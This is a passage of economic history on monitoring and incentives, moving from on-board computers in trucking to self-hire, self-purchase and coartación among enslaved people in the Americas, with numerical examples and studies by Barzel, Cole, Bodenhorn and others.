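Effort on \(x\) always pays the worker \(b\) more than effort on \(y\), so he puts no effort into \(y\), however small the bonus. If \(y\) is valuable, the employer may do better with a fixed wage and no bonus, even though he can measure \(x\) perfectly. This result depends on the two kinds of effort competing. If picking quickly also made people pick more cleanly, the problem would disappear.

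A fixed wage works only if people will do some work without a bonus or a threat. Planters could expect little such work from field hands, but when the crop was cotton, an overseer could look into the basket as he weighed it and punish people for trash as well as for light weight. Careless pruning was harder to spot, so a vineyard owner who used an easy measure of speed to drive people faster could have lost more than he gained.

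### Computers in trucks

Some American truck drivers own their trucks, and others drive a company's truck. A driver can speed, take a long break and still arrive on time, but this wears out the truck. An owner-driver pays for the wear, so he has a reason to drive steadily. In Barzel's terms, he holds the residual on the attribute he controls. But an owner-driver can refuse a load, by a convention known as "no forced dispatch", which makes it harder for the company to arrange a return load while the truck is away from its base.

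In the late 1980s companies began installing on-board computers in trucks. The simplest, trip recorders, cost about $500 and logged a truck's speed, braking and fuel use. More expensive systems also reported the truck's location and let dispatchers exchange messages with the driver. A company could now see how an employee had driven, so it had less reason to let drivers own their trucks. Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, tested this with census surveys of 19,308 trucks in 1987, when hardly any had computers, and 35,204 in 1992.

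| Usual distance from base | Trucks with owner-drivers, 1987 | Trucks with owner-drivers, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 miles | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| 50 to 200 miles | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| Over 200 miles | 21.1% | 13.9% |
| All distances | 14.6% | 10.1% |

Driver ownership fell everywhere, including on short trips, where few trucks had computers, so something else must have contributed. To isolate the effect of the computers, Baker and Hubbard grouped trucks by state, product, trailer and distance, such as long hauls of food in refrigerated vans from California, and checked whether driver ownership fell most in the groups that gained the most computers. Comparing changes in this way removes the effect of any difference between groups that stayed the same over the five years.

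Estimates from the 426 groups that had both kinds of driver in both years imply that when the share of trucks with computers rises from zero to a fifth, driver ownership falls by about 8 per cent, for instance from 14.6 to 13.5 per cent of trucks. On long hauls, where drivers have the most chance to speed and then rest, it falls by 15 per cent. Computers would account for slightly more than a quarter of the total decline.

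The result depends somewhat on the method. Using estimated shares for all 3,676 groups gave larger effects, of 13 and 17 per cent. A simpler calculation on all the groups gave a small effect that was not statistically different from zero. Baker and Hubbard explain that nearly half the groups had no owner-drivers in either year, so the share there could not fall. Companies also chose where to install computers, and may have chosen the kinds of work they already planned to take over.

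Companies had less to gain from controlling trucks that rarely find return loads, such as logging and livestock trucks, because there was little to argue about after the delivery. As expected, driver ownership fell less among these trucks when computers were introduced. Easier measurement removed a reason for drivers to own their trucks, but companies mostly took over ownership where driver ownership had been causing them trouble.

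Drivers didn't necessarily lose by this. A company could give more of its loads to employees, but it could not confiscate a driver's truck, and it had to offer employees terms they would accept because they could quit. Some drivers may have been glad not to risk their savings on a truck. A slave whose owner took away his free afternoon could not demand anything in return. The trucking evidence therefore supports the claim that cheaper measurement shifts control to the employer, but it doesn't show how much worse off a worker becomes when he cannot leave.

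Baker and Hubbard also note that companies rarely use owner-drivers on jobs that include services such as sorting cargo. Holmström and Milgrom's model would explain this, since owning the truck gives a driver a strong incentive to maintain it but not to sort cargo well.

Baker and Hubbard, in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, found that on-board computer features that monitored how people drove led shippers to carry more goods in their own trucks, while features that showed dispatchers where trucks were, and so helped them use the trucks better, led shippers to hire outside carriers more. Making information easier to get can therefore spread control as well as concentrate it, depending on what the information reveals.

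### When control costs goodwill

Close monitoring may also make people less willing to work. In an experiment the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld published in 2006, one player chose how much of his money to give to a second player, who received twice that amount. The second player could either require a small minimum or leave the first free to choose. Many players gave less when the second player required a minimum than when he trusted them. Some would have given more than the minimum anyway, and apparently resented being forced.

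*Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2012) repeated the experiment four times with 476 people. It largely confirmed that control has this hidden drawback, but found that the drawback was usually too small to cancel much of the benefit. Both experiments tested a forced minimum, which is not quite the same as being watched, and the players had much less at stake than a worker does.

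Baker and Hubbard found that trucks with computers monitoring the driver used fuel more efficiently than trucks without, and that the difference was greater for company drivers than for owner-drivers. Owner-drivers already had a reason to save fuel, so we would expect a larger gain among company drivers if the computers worked mainly by discouraging careless driving. The fuel figures gave no sign that company drivers resented being monitored and drove worse as a result.

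When people respond to being measured by withdrawing goodwill, the loss depends on how much they would otherwise have done willingly. A planter risked little by weighing the cotton of a slave who picked only to avoid a whipping, because that slave had little goodwill to withdraw. A master who relied on a craftsman's willing work had more to lose if he began to check every piece against a target.

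## Self-hire: paying the owner a fixed fee

Some owners stopped checking their slaves' work and took a regular fixed fee instead. Under self-hire, a slave found paid work and kept whatever was left after the fee and living expenses. Americans called this "hiring one's own time." It was common in southern towns, where slaves used it to run barbershops, bathhouses, and food and transport businesses.

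### The terms of the bargain

Under self-hire, some slaves in Savannah and Charleston found their own jobs, provided for themselves and paid their owners every month or every year. In ordinary hiring out, an owner rented a slave to an employer, who gave the orders. The encyclopedia entry *Hiring Time for Wages* quotes Olmsted on a Virginia coal mine that rented most of its slaves for $120 to $200 a year each and also fed and clothed them.

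Frederick Douglass, later a famous abolitionist, hired his own time in Baltimore in 1838 and described the terms in his 1845 autobiography. He worked as a caulker, sealing the seams of ships, and could earn $1.50 a day. He owed his master, Hugh Auld, $3 at the end of every week, whether or not he had found work. This fee, together with food, lodging, clothes and tools, brought his weekly expenses to about $6. A full six-day week left him $3, but if he lost two days to rain he saved nothing.

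Before this, Douglass had handed over all his wages, usually $6 or $7 a week, and lived at Auld's expense. If his upkeep cost Auld about $3, Auld had been clearing $3 or $4 in an ordinary week. The fee gave Auld about the same amount without having to look after Douglass. Douglass thought it a hard bargain but preferred it to the old arrangement, and wrote that he was ready to work night and day. In August he went to a religious meeting outside the city and paid late. Auld threatened to whip him and ended the arrangement, and a few weeks later Douglass escaped.

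Other owners collected less often. Marguerita, a young woman who appeared before a Louisiana court in 1777, paid her master 4 pesos a month and did day work to buy her clothes. Nat, a North Carolina boatman whose case came to court in 1851, paid $80 a year for his time and split the boat's earnings equally with a white partner.

Brazilians called such workers *escravos de ganho*, from the word for earnings. Reis's *Ganhadores* (2019) describes them in Salvador, where the men carried goods and passengers through the streets and the women sold food, cloth and other wares. They agreed on a weekly sum with their owners and kept anything they earned above it. Many also did housework for their owners before going out to earn. Some slaves in Brazilian towns lived apart from their owners, and others had to pay every day. Those who came back without the money could expect punishment. John Shillibeer,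 a British traveller, told of a man who killed himself because he could not make up the sum and feared what his master would do.

Andrada (2025), in *Alguns aspectos quantitativos da escravidão urbana no Recife (1827-1837)*, collected newspaper notices that offered work to slaves in Recife, a port in north-eastern Brazil. The median pay was 320 réis a day. This is a wage, not the fee a slave paid his owner, and it is often unclear from the notices whether a slave was self-hired or rented out. A government notice of 1833 valued a slave's daily food at 120 réis, so a self-hired slave on median pay would have had roughly 200 réis a day to divide with his owner. Over 300 working days that comes to 60,000 réis, which would add up to the median price of a slave, 345,000 réis, in under six years.

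An owner could live on this income without doing much. In 1827 Brazil's finance minister, the Marquis of Queluz, proposed a tax on *escravos de ganho*, complaining that idle people avoided useful trades once they had two or three such slaves.

### Why a fee could pay better than supervision

To supervise a porter, an owner would have had to follow him around the city from one short job to the next. With a fixed fee, the owner only had to check whether the money had arrived. The porter kept whatever he earned beyond the fee and his upkeep, so he had a reason to work hard when nobody was watching.

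A seller who pays a fixed fee keeps all the money from each extra sale, and nobody has to count what was sold. A commission gives a weaker incentive and requires that count. One Recife notice offered cake sellers 80 réis for every 320 they took, so three-quarters of each extra sale went to the person who supplied the cakes. Andrada interprets such offers as a way to discourage careless selling.

In the earlier numerical example, an owner who supervised a slave cleared 27 a year. Suppose he stops supervising and charges the slave a fixed fee of 35. The slave now produces 85, spends 38 on his upkeep, pays the fee and keeps 12.

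| Arrangement | Output | Upkeep | Supervision | Left with the slave | Owner's net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision in a trade that is hard to watch | 80 | 38 | 15 | 0 | 27 |
| Self-hire in the same trade | 85 | 38 | 0 | 12 | 35 |
| Supervision in a trade that is easy to watch | 90 | 39 | 5 | 0 | 46 |

As a free man working at his own pace, he would have cleared only 33. That is less than the fee, so self-hire makes him work harder than he would if free. He must produce about 73 to cover the fee and his upkeep, and he produces another 12 because he can keep it.

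The owner would net 60 if policing were free. Under supervision he loses some amount \(L\) to supervisors' pay and shirking together, and under self-hire he receives a fee \(F\). He prefers supervision when

\[
60 - L > F, \quad\text{or}\quad L < 60 - F.
\]

With a fee of 35, the owner does better with supervision only if its total losses are below 25. In the trade that is hard to watch, they are 33, with 18 from shirking and 15 from the cost of supervision. If the loss from shirking stayed at 18, supervision would have to cost less than 7 for the owner to prefer it. In the trade that is easy to watch, the losses are only 14, so an owner there would turn down the fee. The same reasoning may explain why self-hire was mainly an urban practice.

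The historian Juliet Walker found that owners could charge self-hired slaves more than other employers would pay to rent them. We would expect this if supervision was expensive, since a self-hired slave could offer more because he didn't have to pay someone to watch him, as an employer would. But he could also choose the jobs that suited him best, which his owner might not have known how to do, so the higher fees could reflect his knowledge as well as his effort.

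Owners could sometimes get skilled, careful work from slaves without letting them keep any of the proceeds. Elizabeth Keckley, who later made dresses for Mary Todd Lincoln, was a slave in St. Louis when her sewing supported seventeen people in her owner's extended family. The family let her keep none of the money, and she worked until her health began to fail. Dressmaking may have been easier to control than portering, because customers inspected each dress and the family could ask them what they had paid.

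### Setting the fee and collecting it

The owner in the example can't see that the slave has 12 left. If he asks for 50, the slave can't pay, since only 47 of the 85 remains after upkeep. If he asks for 20, he gives up money he could have had. If he starts low and raises the fee whenever the slave seems to be doing well, he runs into the ratchet effect again.

Going wages helped owners set the fee. An owner in Recife could read in the newspaper that bricklayers' labourers usually earned between 320 and 400 réis a day. A fee based on a trade's usual pay, rather than on what one person earned last month, gives workers no reason to hold back, as with the common task on the rice coast. The best workers in the trade would then keep a good deal of their earnings. In Tennessee, enslaved men who ran their own barbershop went to court in the 1840s over $2,424 of its takings, which they had lent to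 someone who failed to repay it.

A fixed fee also puts the risk of a bad week on the slave. A share of the slave's earnings would have divided that risk, but the owner would then have had to find out how much the slave earned. When a slave missed a payment, the owner could not tell whether the slave had been idle or had found no work. Under self-hire, though, he had to judge the slave's effort only when the payment was short.

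The owner also ran a greater risk of losing the slave. Suppose he could sell the man in the example for 270. If self-hire raises the chance of escape by three percentage points a year, it costs him about 8 a year on average, which cancels the gain from charging 35 instead of netting 27. An owner might therefore refuse self-hire in a town near free territory even if supervision was expensive there.

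### Why the owner kept legal title

An owner who expected only a fee could have freed the slave and collected the same sum as a debt. Barzel argues that owners kept formal ownership because it made the fee cheaper to collect. A creditor could claim a free man's earnings but had to find them first. An owner could call the slave home, whip him, sell him or rent him to someone else. The threat of this would often have been enough to make him pay.

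Title also gave the owner other advantages. An owner in a Brazilian town could sell his slave to the countryside if prices rose on the plantations, and he could raise the fee or cancel the arrangement whenever he liked. These powers would have made the slave's 12 less secure and so weakened his reason to earn it. An owner who wanted the fee to keep working as an incentive had to use them sparingly.

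Barzel suggests that slaves passed up full freedom because free black people had a precarious position in the South and because becoming free would have meant losing a master's protection. Such protection had some commercial value. Spencer, an enslaved house painter in Alabama in the 1850s, sold his services around town and kept what remained after paying for his own hire. William Hoke, who had rented him for the year, agreed to sue any customer who refused to pay. But few slaves had the choice that Barzel describes. Barzel quotes Stampp's observation that most slaves eagerly accepted self-hire, but this shows only that they preferred it to supervision, not that they preferred it to freedom.

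The owner's legal title to the slave also left the ownership of the slave's savings open to dispute. In South Carolina, a self-hired woman saved what she earned above her monthly fee, bought another slave named Sally, and freed her. The woman's owner claimed that her savings, and therefore Sally, belonged to him. In 1792 the court held that the fee had already given him what he bargained for, and the jury found for Sally without leaving the jury box. This was a rare case of a court turning a slave's economic right into something close to a legal one, and later courts seldom ruled so favorably for slaves.

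### Why states banned it and how far the bans worked

Kentucky banned self-hire in 1802, and most southern states had similar laws by the middle of the century. Legislatures controlled by slave owners probably forbade the practice, even if it made individual owners richer, because it harmed other owners. A runaway could hide more easily in a town where many slaves found their own work and lodgings, and slaves who saw others living this way might resent their own supervision. Barzel makes a similar point about manumission, which was unpopular partly because communities of free black people would have made escape easier.

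Judges gave reasons of this kind. Spencer had also arranged a year's work for another slave, George, at $140, payable to George's owner. The Supreme Court of Alabama voided a contract of this sort in 1856, warning of its "pernicious effect upon the slave community". In Nat's case, a North Carolina court called self-hire "quasi emancipation" and blamed it on citizens who opposed slavery. Some owners may have used self-hire to get around laws against freeing slaves, and these owners were not trying to maximize their income.

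Alabama fined owners $50 for allowing self-hire and let any white person take a self-hired slave to a justice of the peace to be jailed. Virginia gave informers a share of the fine, two-thirds in one 1841 case. Some owners tried to escape punishment by ending the arrangement just before a grand jury met. In 1824 a North Carolina court responded by ordering the sheriff to hire out a slave even though his owner had already called him home.

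Enforcement could harm the slave more than the owner. A Maryland woman named Henny hired herself out for several years from about 1812, until people threatened to enforce the law against masters who allowed this. The threat set off a quarrel within the family that owned her. One family member sold her to a Georgia slave trader, and she never saw her children again.

Elsewhere the authorities were more tolerant. Edmund, a Tennessee slave, escaped while hiring his own time from a man who had rented him. In 1847 the state's highest court refused to make that man pay the owner for the loss, because the owner had regularly allowed Edmund similar freedom. A North Carolina court convicted Nat, but a higher court reversed the judgment because the first court lacked jurisdiction. Prosecutors there were still bringing such charges at the end of the 1850s. *laws concerning slaves*, a local-history page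 on Wilson County, reproduces an indictment accusing a slave named Dennis of hiring his own time in January 1859 with his master's permission.

We can't learn from court records how many owners the bans deterred, because owners who obeyed the law don't appear in them as offenders. But self-hire plainly continued despite the bans. A fine of $50 would have been less than Nat's fee for one year, so an owner who expected to be caught only occasionally could still profit. Neighbours who rented or employed self-hired slaves also had little reason to report them.

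Brazilian authorities complained about *escravos de ganho* but never abolished self-hire. Andrada quotes the historians Francisco Luna and Herbert Klein, who attribute this to owners' profits. Profit can't be the whole explanation, because self-hire was profitable in the United States as well. Brazilian towns also depended heavily on these workers to move goods and people.

Salvador tried to control them instead. In March 1857 its council required street workers, slave or free, to register and wear a numbered metal tag. According to the version printed in a local newspaper, registration and the tag together cost 5,000 réis, about the price of fifteen kilograms of meat. Workers without a tag faced eight days in jail and a fine. Reis writes that when the rules came into force on 1 June, enslaved and freed African porters stopped work together for about ten days, leaving almost the whole free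 population without anyone to carry its goods.

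## Self-purchase and the owner's promise to free

Under self-hire, an owner sold a slave his own time by the week or year but kept the legal title, which he also sold under self-purchase. A porter who had money left after paying his fee could save it and offer his owner a lump sum for his freedom. The owner would agree only if the sum was worth more to him than the porter's future work, and the porter would save only if he trusted the owner to free him.

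### How a slave could outbid other buyers

Moes (1960), in *The Economics of Slavery in the Ante Bellum South*, argued that a slave could usually outbid anyone else for himself, partly because he had "a sentimental attachment to his person". Another owner would pay only for the work he could get from the slave through supervision, but a slave working for his freedom would produce more and so could offer more. Moes was comparing slaves who hoped for freedom with slaves who didn't, rather than with free workers, though he thought this hope might make a slave work even harder than free people ordinarily do.

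Suppose supervised work brings the owner \(N\) a year, and the slave has \(n\) working years left. If the slave is working for his freedom he can pay \(S\) a year, and he pays for \(m\) years. At an interest rate \(r\), the owner does at least as well by selling if

\[
\sum_{t=1}^{m}\frac{S}{(1+r)^t} \;\ge\; \sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{N}{(1+r)^t}.
\]

Each side is a present value, which counts later payments for less because the owner could earn interest on money received sooner. The right-hand side is roughly what another owner would pay for the slave.

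The man in the earlier example earns his owner 27 a year in a trade where effort is hard to monitor. If he has 21 working years left and interest is 8 per cent, this income is worth about 270 now. Suppose the hope of freedom makes him work as hard as he would if policing cost nothing, so that he produces 100, lives on 40 and pays his owner 60 a year.

| Where the slave works | Owner's yearly net under supervision | Present value over 21 years | Years of paying 60 to match it |
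|---|---|---|---|
| Policing is free | 60 | 601 | 21 |
| Trade that is easy to watch | 46 | 461 | 13 |
| Trade that is hard to watch | 27 | 270 | 6 |

If policing costs the owner nothing, the slave finishes paying only when his working life is over, as Barzel pointed out. In the trade that is hard to monitor, he can buy his freedom in six years. The owner could ask for more than 270, since nobody else can sell the slave his freedom, and any price below 601 would still leave him some working years as a free man.

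Fogel and Engerman found that payments sometimes went on for two decades or more, but some skilled slaves bought their freedom within ten years. Barzel infers that a decade of payments was worth more to the owner than the slave's supervised work for the rest of his life, and therefore that policing these slaves had been expensive. His inference assumes that owners cared only about money, but an owner who was fond of a slave might have accepted less than the slave was worth.

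Some employers saw the advantage. Emanuel Quivers, an enslaved foreman at the Tredegar Iron Works in Richmond, earned $1.25 a day for himself and within four years had bought freedom for himself, his wife and his four children. A tobacco manufacturer said that almost every slave in his factory made at least $5 a month for himself and some made as much as $28.

The economist Ronald Findlay built a formal model of self-purchase in 1975. In the model, as *Manumission in Nineteenth Century Virginia* (Bodenhorn 2010) describes it, the owner uses both coercion and payments to get work out of the slave. The slave saves part of the payments and buys his freedom once his savings cover the income the owner will lose. The model relates the share of his life he spends in slavery, \(t^*/T\), to his productivity and the cost of monitoring him, where \(t^*\) is the age at freedom and \(T\) the expected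 lifespan. Bodenhorn objects that the model deals almost entirely with the owner's choices, since the slave decides only how much of his earnings to save.

### Why a slave might not believe the owner

After six years, the man in the hard-to-watch trade has paid his owner 360. The law let the owner keep both the money and the slave, and freeing him would mean giving up 27 a year for another 15 years, which is worth about 230. An owner who cares only about wealth would refuse to free him, and a slave who foresees this will never make the first payment. The slave will do as little as he can get away with, and the owner will net only 27 a year, which leaves him poorer than if the law had made him keep his promise.

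An owner could also cheat without openly refusing to free the slave. He could raise the price whenever the slave came close to it, or sell him to someone who had promised nothing. An honest owner might die and leave the slave to less honest heirs.

In Rome, slaves often bought their freedom with a *peculium*, a fund that legally already belonged to the master. But a slave would not have built up the fund if he had expected the master to take it, so the master profited from a reputation for leaving such funds alone.

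Roman law offered slaves some protection against an owner who sold them to escape a promise of freedom. A master could free a slave on condition that the slave first did or paid something. Silva Júnior (2020), in *No limiar da escravidão*, explains that such a person, called a *statuliber*, remained a slave until he met the condition, and any children born in the meantime were fully slaves. His master could in principle sell him, but he could still gain his freedom from the new owner by meeting the condition.

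Moes believed that Roman slavery declined because masters found it so profitable to let slaves buy their freedom once wars no longer supplied cheap captives. Temin (2001) argues in *The Labor Supply of the Early Roman Empire* that frequent manumission gave slaves a reason to cooperate with their owners. Slaves must have seen enough masters keep their promises of freedom to think the effort worthwhile.

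### What made promises hold

An owner with several slaves had a reason to keep his word, because the others would see what he did. Suppose the owner in the example asks for eight years of payments instead of six. These are worth about 345, or 75 more than the 270 he would get by supervising the man. After the eighth payment, he could gain about 213 by refusing to free the man. But if three other slaves would have taken the same offer and now won't, he loses about 75 on each, or about 225 in total, which is slightly more than he gained by cheating.

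At the six-year price, the owner makes only about 7 on each sale, so cheating one slave would be unprofitable only if more than thirty others lost faith in him as a result. An owner who charges well above a slave's market value may therefore be easier to trust, because he has more profit to lose. His reputation also depends on the slaves remembering how he treated the others, and an owner who could reset an emulated mind might be able to prevent that.

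According to a study that Bodenhorn cites, owners who freed slaves held fewer than ten on average and freed three. With so few slaves involved, an owner's reputation alone would often have been a weak guarantee that he would keep a promise to free them.

John McDonogh, a Louisiana brickmaker, made an agreement with all his slaves at once. He gave them Saturday afternoons to work for themselves, and they used their earnings to buy more of the week from him until they owned all of it. In 1842 about eighty of them sailed for Liberia, the West African colony for free black Americans. McDonogh wrote that in about sixteen years they had earned him enough to buy twice as many slaves as he had sent. Cole, whose study of Louisiana is discussed below, calls the story apocryphal and cites Fenoaltea. But Fenoaltea's objection was that McDonogh's slaves were skilled building workers, not field hands,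 which makes the profit easier to believe, though the amount is still McDonogh's own claim.

Other owners planned such schemes over many years. Burin's *Slave Manumissions* studies the 560 slaveholders who had sent about 6,000 people to Liberia by 1860. These owners said that their programmes prepared slaves for freedom, but they also expected to benefit themselves. Moes reports, however, that only 344 of the roughly 12,000 people whom the American Colonization Society, the founder of Liberia, sent to Africa had bought their freedom with money.

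McDonogh's slaves got something for each payment, so if he had gone back on the agreement halfway through, they would already have had the use of the days they had paid for. Instalments gave much less protection when a slave received nothing until he had paid his full price, because each payment increased what he stood to lose.

An owner could instead free the slave first and collect the money later, in which case the owner had to trust the slave. Alexander Hays, whose master had bought him for $300, paid the master $550 plus interest after seven years of freedom. Another master let a slave go to California to mine gold, and the man soon sent back $1,500 for his freedom. Extending credit was usually safer for Roman masters, because they could require a freed slave to keep working for them.

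### Help from brokers, relatives and courts

A slave whose owner would not make or keep a promise to free him could look for someone else who would. In Maryland, some slave owners worked as manumission brokers. The slave asked a broker to buy him and offered a period of diligent work in return. The broker agreed on a price with the current owner, set the length of service, and filed a deed with the county court that legally bound the broker to free the slave when the service ended. If the slave didn't work as promised, the broker could sell him to anyone.

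Under this arrangement, the broker was willing to lend because he owned the slave until the debt was paid off, and the deed gave the slave more assurance than the broker's word alone. Maryland also had a special court for disputes between owners and slaves they had promised to free after a number of years.

Many slaves were bought by free relatives, who would have had little reason to cheat them. In states that restricted manumission, a slave could also give his savings to a free black person he trusted, who bought him and let him live as a free man. Moes notes that the slave then depended entirely on that person's honesty and could face serious legal trouble if his nominal owner died.

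Courts sometimes protected slaves' savings. When a North Carolina planter died, his slaves had money from cotton grown on their own plots. In 1845 the state's supreme court refused to distribute it among his heirs, and Bodenhorn says the judges in effect treated the slaves as creditors of the estate. He adds that the system of promising rewards might have collapsed if slaves had learned that no one would enforce such agreements. Virginia courts sometimes ordered an owner to free a slave who had met the terms of a recorded deed, but not one who had only a spoken promise.

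### Louisiana before and after 1803

Under Spanish rule, slaves in Louisiana had a legal right to buy themselves, and a slave with enough money could sue an owner who refused to sell. If they disagreed about the price, the slave, the owner and the court each had an assessor, and the slave became free on paying the assessed value. Only about one case in seven needed a court to set the price, presumably because both sides could guess what it would decide. After the United States bought Louisiana in 1803, the new administrators and local slaveholders abolished the right to sue.

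In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Cole (2005) used this change to study how the law affected the price and frequency of manumission between 1725 and 1820. The historian Gwendolyn Hall and her team had searched archives in America, France and Spain for every surviving document on slavery in Louisiana. Their databases contain more than 100,000 slave records and about 4,060 manumission records.

Cole tested whether slaves paid a fair price for their freedom by comparing 400 such payments with 5,512 ordinary slave sales from 1770 to 1820. He included only people aged 30 or over whose owners had sold them individually, and allowed for differences in age, sex, skin colour, skill, health, parish and year.

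| | Up to 1804 | 1804 to 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of freed slaves who bought themselves, New Orleans | 19.5% | 14.9% |
| Share who bought themselves, rural Louisiana | 10.3% | 8.3% |
| Share whom someone else bought free, New Orleans | 22.2% | 16.5% |
| Share whom someone else bought free, rural Louisiana | 11.2% | 25.0% |
| Price of freedom compared with market price | About the same | 17 to 20% higher |

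Cole concludes that American owners took advantage of being the only people who could sell a slave his freedom. Owners under Spanish law had the same monopoly, but a slave could get around it by going to court. The higher price also fits the reputation example, in which no court can enforce the owner's promise and he is easier to trust if he earns a premium by keeping it.

The evidence for the premium comes from fairly few cases. One of Cole's two methods compared freed slaves with similar slaves whom owners had sold, but it included only 58 freed slaves from the American period. He also randomly relabelled a third of the years as "American" 1,000 times and found a premium at least as large in 73 trials, so chance could produce a result like his about 7 per cent of the time. Bodenhorn gives the premium in the published article as 19 per cent.

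Slaves who bought themselves may also have been more capable than others of the same age and trade, and so worth more. Cole replies that this would not explain why the premium appeared only after 1803, but it could if losing the right to sue meant that only the most capable slaves could still get their owners to agree to a self-purchase. However, some owners demanded extra years of service that the records leave out, and in those cases the true premium was higher.

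Cole finds that manumissions fell by about two-thirds relative to slave sales. Much of this fall came from a boom in the slave trade. His counts imply roughly 75 manumissions a year both before and after 1804, while slave records rose from under 900 a year to about 3,500. Many of the newly arrived slaves would have had no time to save.

Self-purchase declined. The figures imply that about 515 slaves bought themselves before 1804, probably nearly all of them after 1770, which is about 15 a year. From 1804 to 1820 about 120 did so, or seven or eight a year, although there were many more slaves who might have tried. Besides the change in the right to sue, a law of 1807 prevented owners from freeing most slaves under 30. That law cannot explain the higher prices, because Cole compared only people who were at least 30.

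### Buying freedom at a fixed price in Cuba

The Spanish system was called *coartación*, from a word for restriction, because it limited what an owner could do. In Cuba, the slave and the owner agreed on a price and the slave made a down payment. From then on the slave was a *coartado*, and the owner could not raise the price or sell the slave for more. *An Institution for the Advancement of Slaves into Freedmen?* (Varella and Barcia, 2020) describes María del Carmen, a 25-year-old African woman sold in the town of Jaruco in 1813. Her previous owner had fixed her price at 350 pesos and declared himself bound by it.

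A fixed price removed one of the slave's main reasons to hold back effort, because the owner couldn't ask for more if he earned more than expected. A fixed price was also valuable when slave prices rose, as they did for much of the nineteenth century. Silva Júnior notes that the price of freedom usually followed the market price of slaves, so freedom became harder to buy as prices rose. The price didn't rise for a *coartado* who had settled it early.

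Owners therefore had a growing reason to avoid the system. According to *Wage-Earning Slaves* (Veeser 2025), a review of Varella and Barcia's book on *coartación*, owners made spoken agreements that nobody could later verify, or left written ones unregistered. When *coartados* complained, officials often put them in public shelters while the case was pending. The shelters hired them out and kept their wages, so the slaves lost the income they needed to finish paying. The government had begun to regulate *coartación* in 1842, but this brought in more officials and created more chances for delay and bribery.

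Varella and Barcia conclude that *coartación* was almost always a "false manumission". They could not count how many slaves finished paying, and disputes tend to leave more documents than smooth sales, so their sources may make the system look worse than it was. Some *coartados* saved a good deal. Desideria Granados put together 612 pesos, and Blas Cagigal, working as a drover and stevedore, earned in a few months a third of what he had earned in 28 years on a sugar plantation.

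Paying only part of the price could also benefit a slave. Southern Spaces' *Patchwork Freedoms* describes people around Santiago, in eastern Cuba, who had paid some of their price and still did some work for their owners. Engerman cites an upper estimate of six self-purchases per thousand slaves a year in Cuba in the 1850s, about ten times the American rate for manumissions of every kind. The law may have given slaves a better chance of freedom, even if owners often evaded it.

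### Working badly to lower the price

A slave who hoped to buy himself had a reason to seem worthless until his price was fixed. Olmsted met the executor of an estate that owned a very capable man. The executor thought the man should have earned the estate $150 a year, but in one year he brought in $18 and his medical care cost $45. After everything else had failed, the executor offered him his freedom for a sum that Olmsted believed was $400. The man worked overtime in a tobacco factory, got some help from a free brother in Philadelphia, and soon paid.

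If the man could have brought in $150 a year for 21 years, he would have been worth about $1,500 at 8 per cent interest, so he bought himself for roughly a quarter of that. But the estate was losing $27 a year on him, so $400 was a good offer. Barzel cites the case as evidence that slaves sometimes risked disobedience or feigned illness to lower their price. The archdeacon of Barbados explained resistance to self-purchase there in the same way, warning that a slave would "lessen his value by willful misconduct".

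The story doesn't prove that the man had planned this. He may really have been ill, or he may have refused to work for an estate that gave him nothing. In that case his sudden hard work shows how strongly a promise of freedom could motivate a slave, not that he had been bargaining for one.

Barzel suggests that an owner could prevent such behaviour by making it known that he would never sell any slave his freedom. But an owner may not want to keep this promise either. Once a slave is costing him money, refusing $400 makes him poorer, and a stubborn enough slave can wait for him to give in. An owner could instead charge what similar slaves sold for, however badly this one worked. As with the common task on the rice coast, the slave would then gain nothing by hiding his ability. Prices set by assessors in Louisiana may have had this effect, if the assessors disregarded a slave's recent work.

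### Who became free early in Virginia

Bodenhorn found signs that owners freed more productive slaves first, which we would not expect if slaves mostly gained their freedom by making themselves worthless. Virginia county clerks kept registers of free black residents that often gave their height and complexion. From these he identified 745 people whom owners had freed between 1792 and 1865, and estimated what share of an expected lifetime each had spent in slavery.

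Men, people of mixed race and taller people had spent smaller shares of their lives in slavery. The effect of height came mainly from the tallest two-fifths. Bodenhorn treats height as a sign of strength and health, and argues that productive slaves gained their freedom sooner, either by buying it or through good service.

In the formula, higher productivity alone doesn't free a slave sooner. If a stronger man yields a tenth more under supervision and can also pay a tenth more each year, he needs the same number of years to buy himself. He is freed sooner only if his ability raises what he can pay by a larger percentage than it raises what an owner can force out of him. This is plausible for skilled work, but the registers seldom gave occupations, so Bodenhorn could not check whether owners freed more people in jobs that were hard to observe, as Dari-Mattiacci found in *Slavery and Information*.

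The results have other explanations. People of mixed race were sometimes their owners' children, and an owner might free his child early whatever the child could earn. The data cover only slaves who became free, so age at freedom is weak evidence of a slave's chance of becoming free. Only about a tenth of Virginia's manumission papers record that the slave had paid. Bodenhorn suggests that loyal service built up goodwill that a slave could exchange for freedom. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any act of gratitude can then count as a purchase.

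The findings also changed between versions. The earlier version listed mixed-race slaves, men and tall people as becoming free younger. The abstract of the published article, *Manumission in nineteenth-century Virginia* (Bodenhorn 2011), lists mixed-race slaves, slaves in the tobacco-growing Piedmont, and women with female owners. It also reports that manumission became much less likely after 1831, when Nat Turner led a slave revolt in the state. The revolt didn't make slaves easier to supervise, so the drop probably reflects fear.

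### Why self-purchase stayed rare in the United States

Moes found thousands of American cases of self-purchase, but he accepted that they were few compared with the natural growth of the slave population. They were more common in some places than others. An 1835 census of two districts of Cincinnati found that 476 of 1,129 former slaves had bought themselves. Cincinnati was in a free state across the river from Kentucky, so it attracted people who had already left slavery.

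Most American slaves worked on plantations, where supervision was cheap, so Barzel's and Fenoaltea's accounts both predict that few of them could have outbid their owners. But as Cole points out, this doesn't explain why self-purchase was also rare among skilled slaves and those who looked after animals or worked in the house.

Legal restrictions are an obvious explanation for the low rate of manumission. The Mises Institute, an American organisation that argues for free markets, lists seven states that had outlawed manumission by the Civil War, and quotes the economist Mark Thornton, who blames legal restrictions, not lack of interest. Other states required owners to post a large bond, or required freed people to leave. A Virginia law of 1806 let officials sell freed people back into slavery if they stayed in the state more than twelve months.

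People often ignored these laws. By 1860, between a quarter and a third of Virginia's free black residents were living there illegally. In Louisiana, an 1830 law required freed slaves to leave the state unless local officials made an exception, but none of the 1,770 people freed in New Orleans between 1827 and 1846 had to leave. Still, a slave deciding whether to save for ten years to buy his freedom could not know that officials would be lenient, and the risk of having to leave his family would have made freedom worth less to him.

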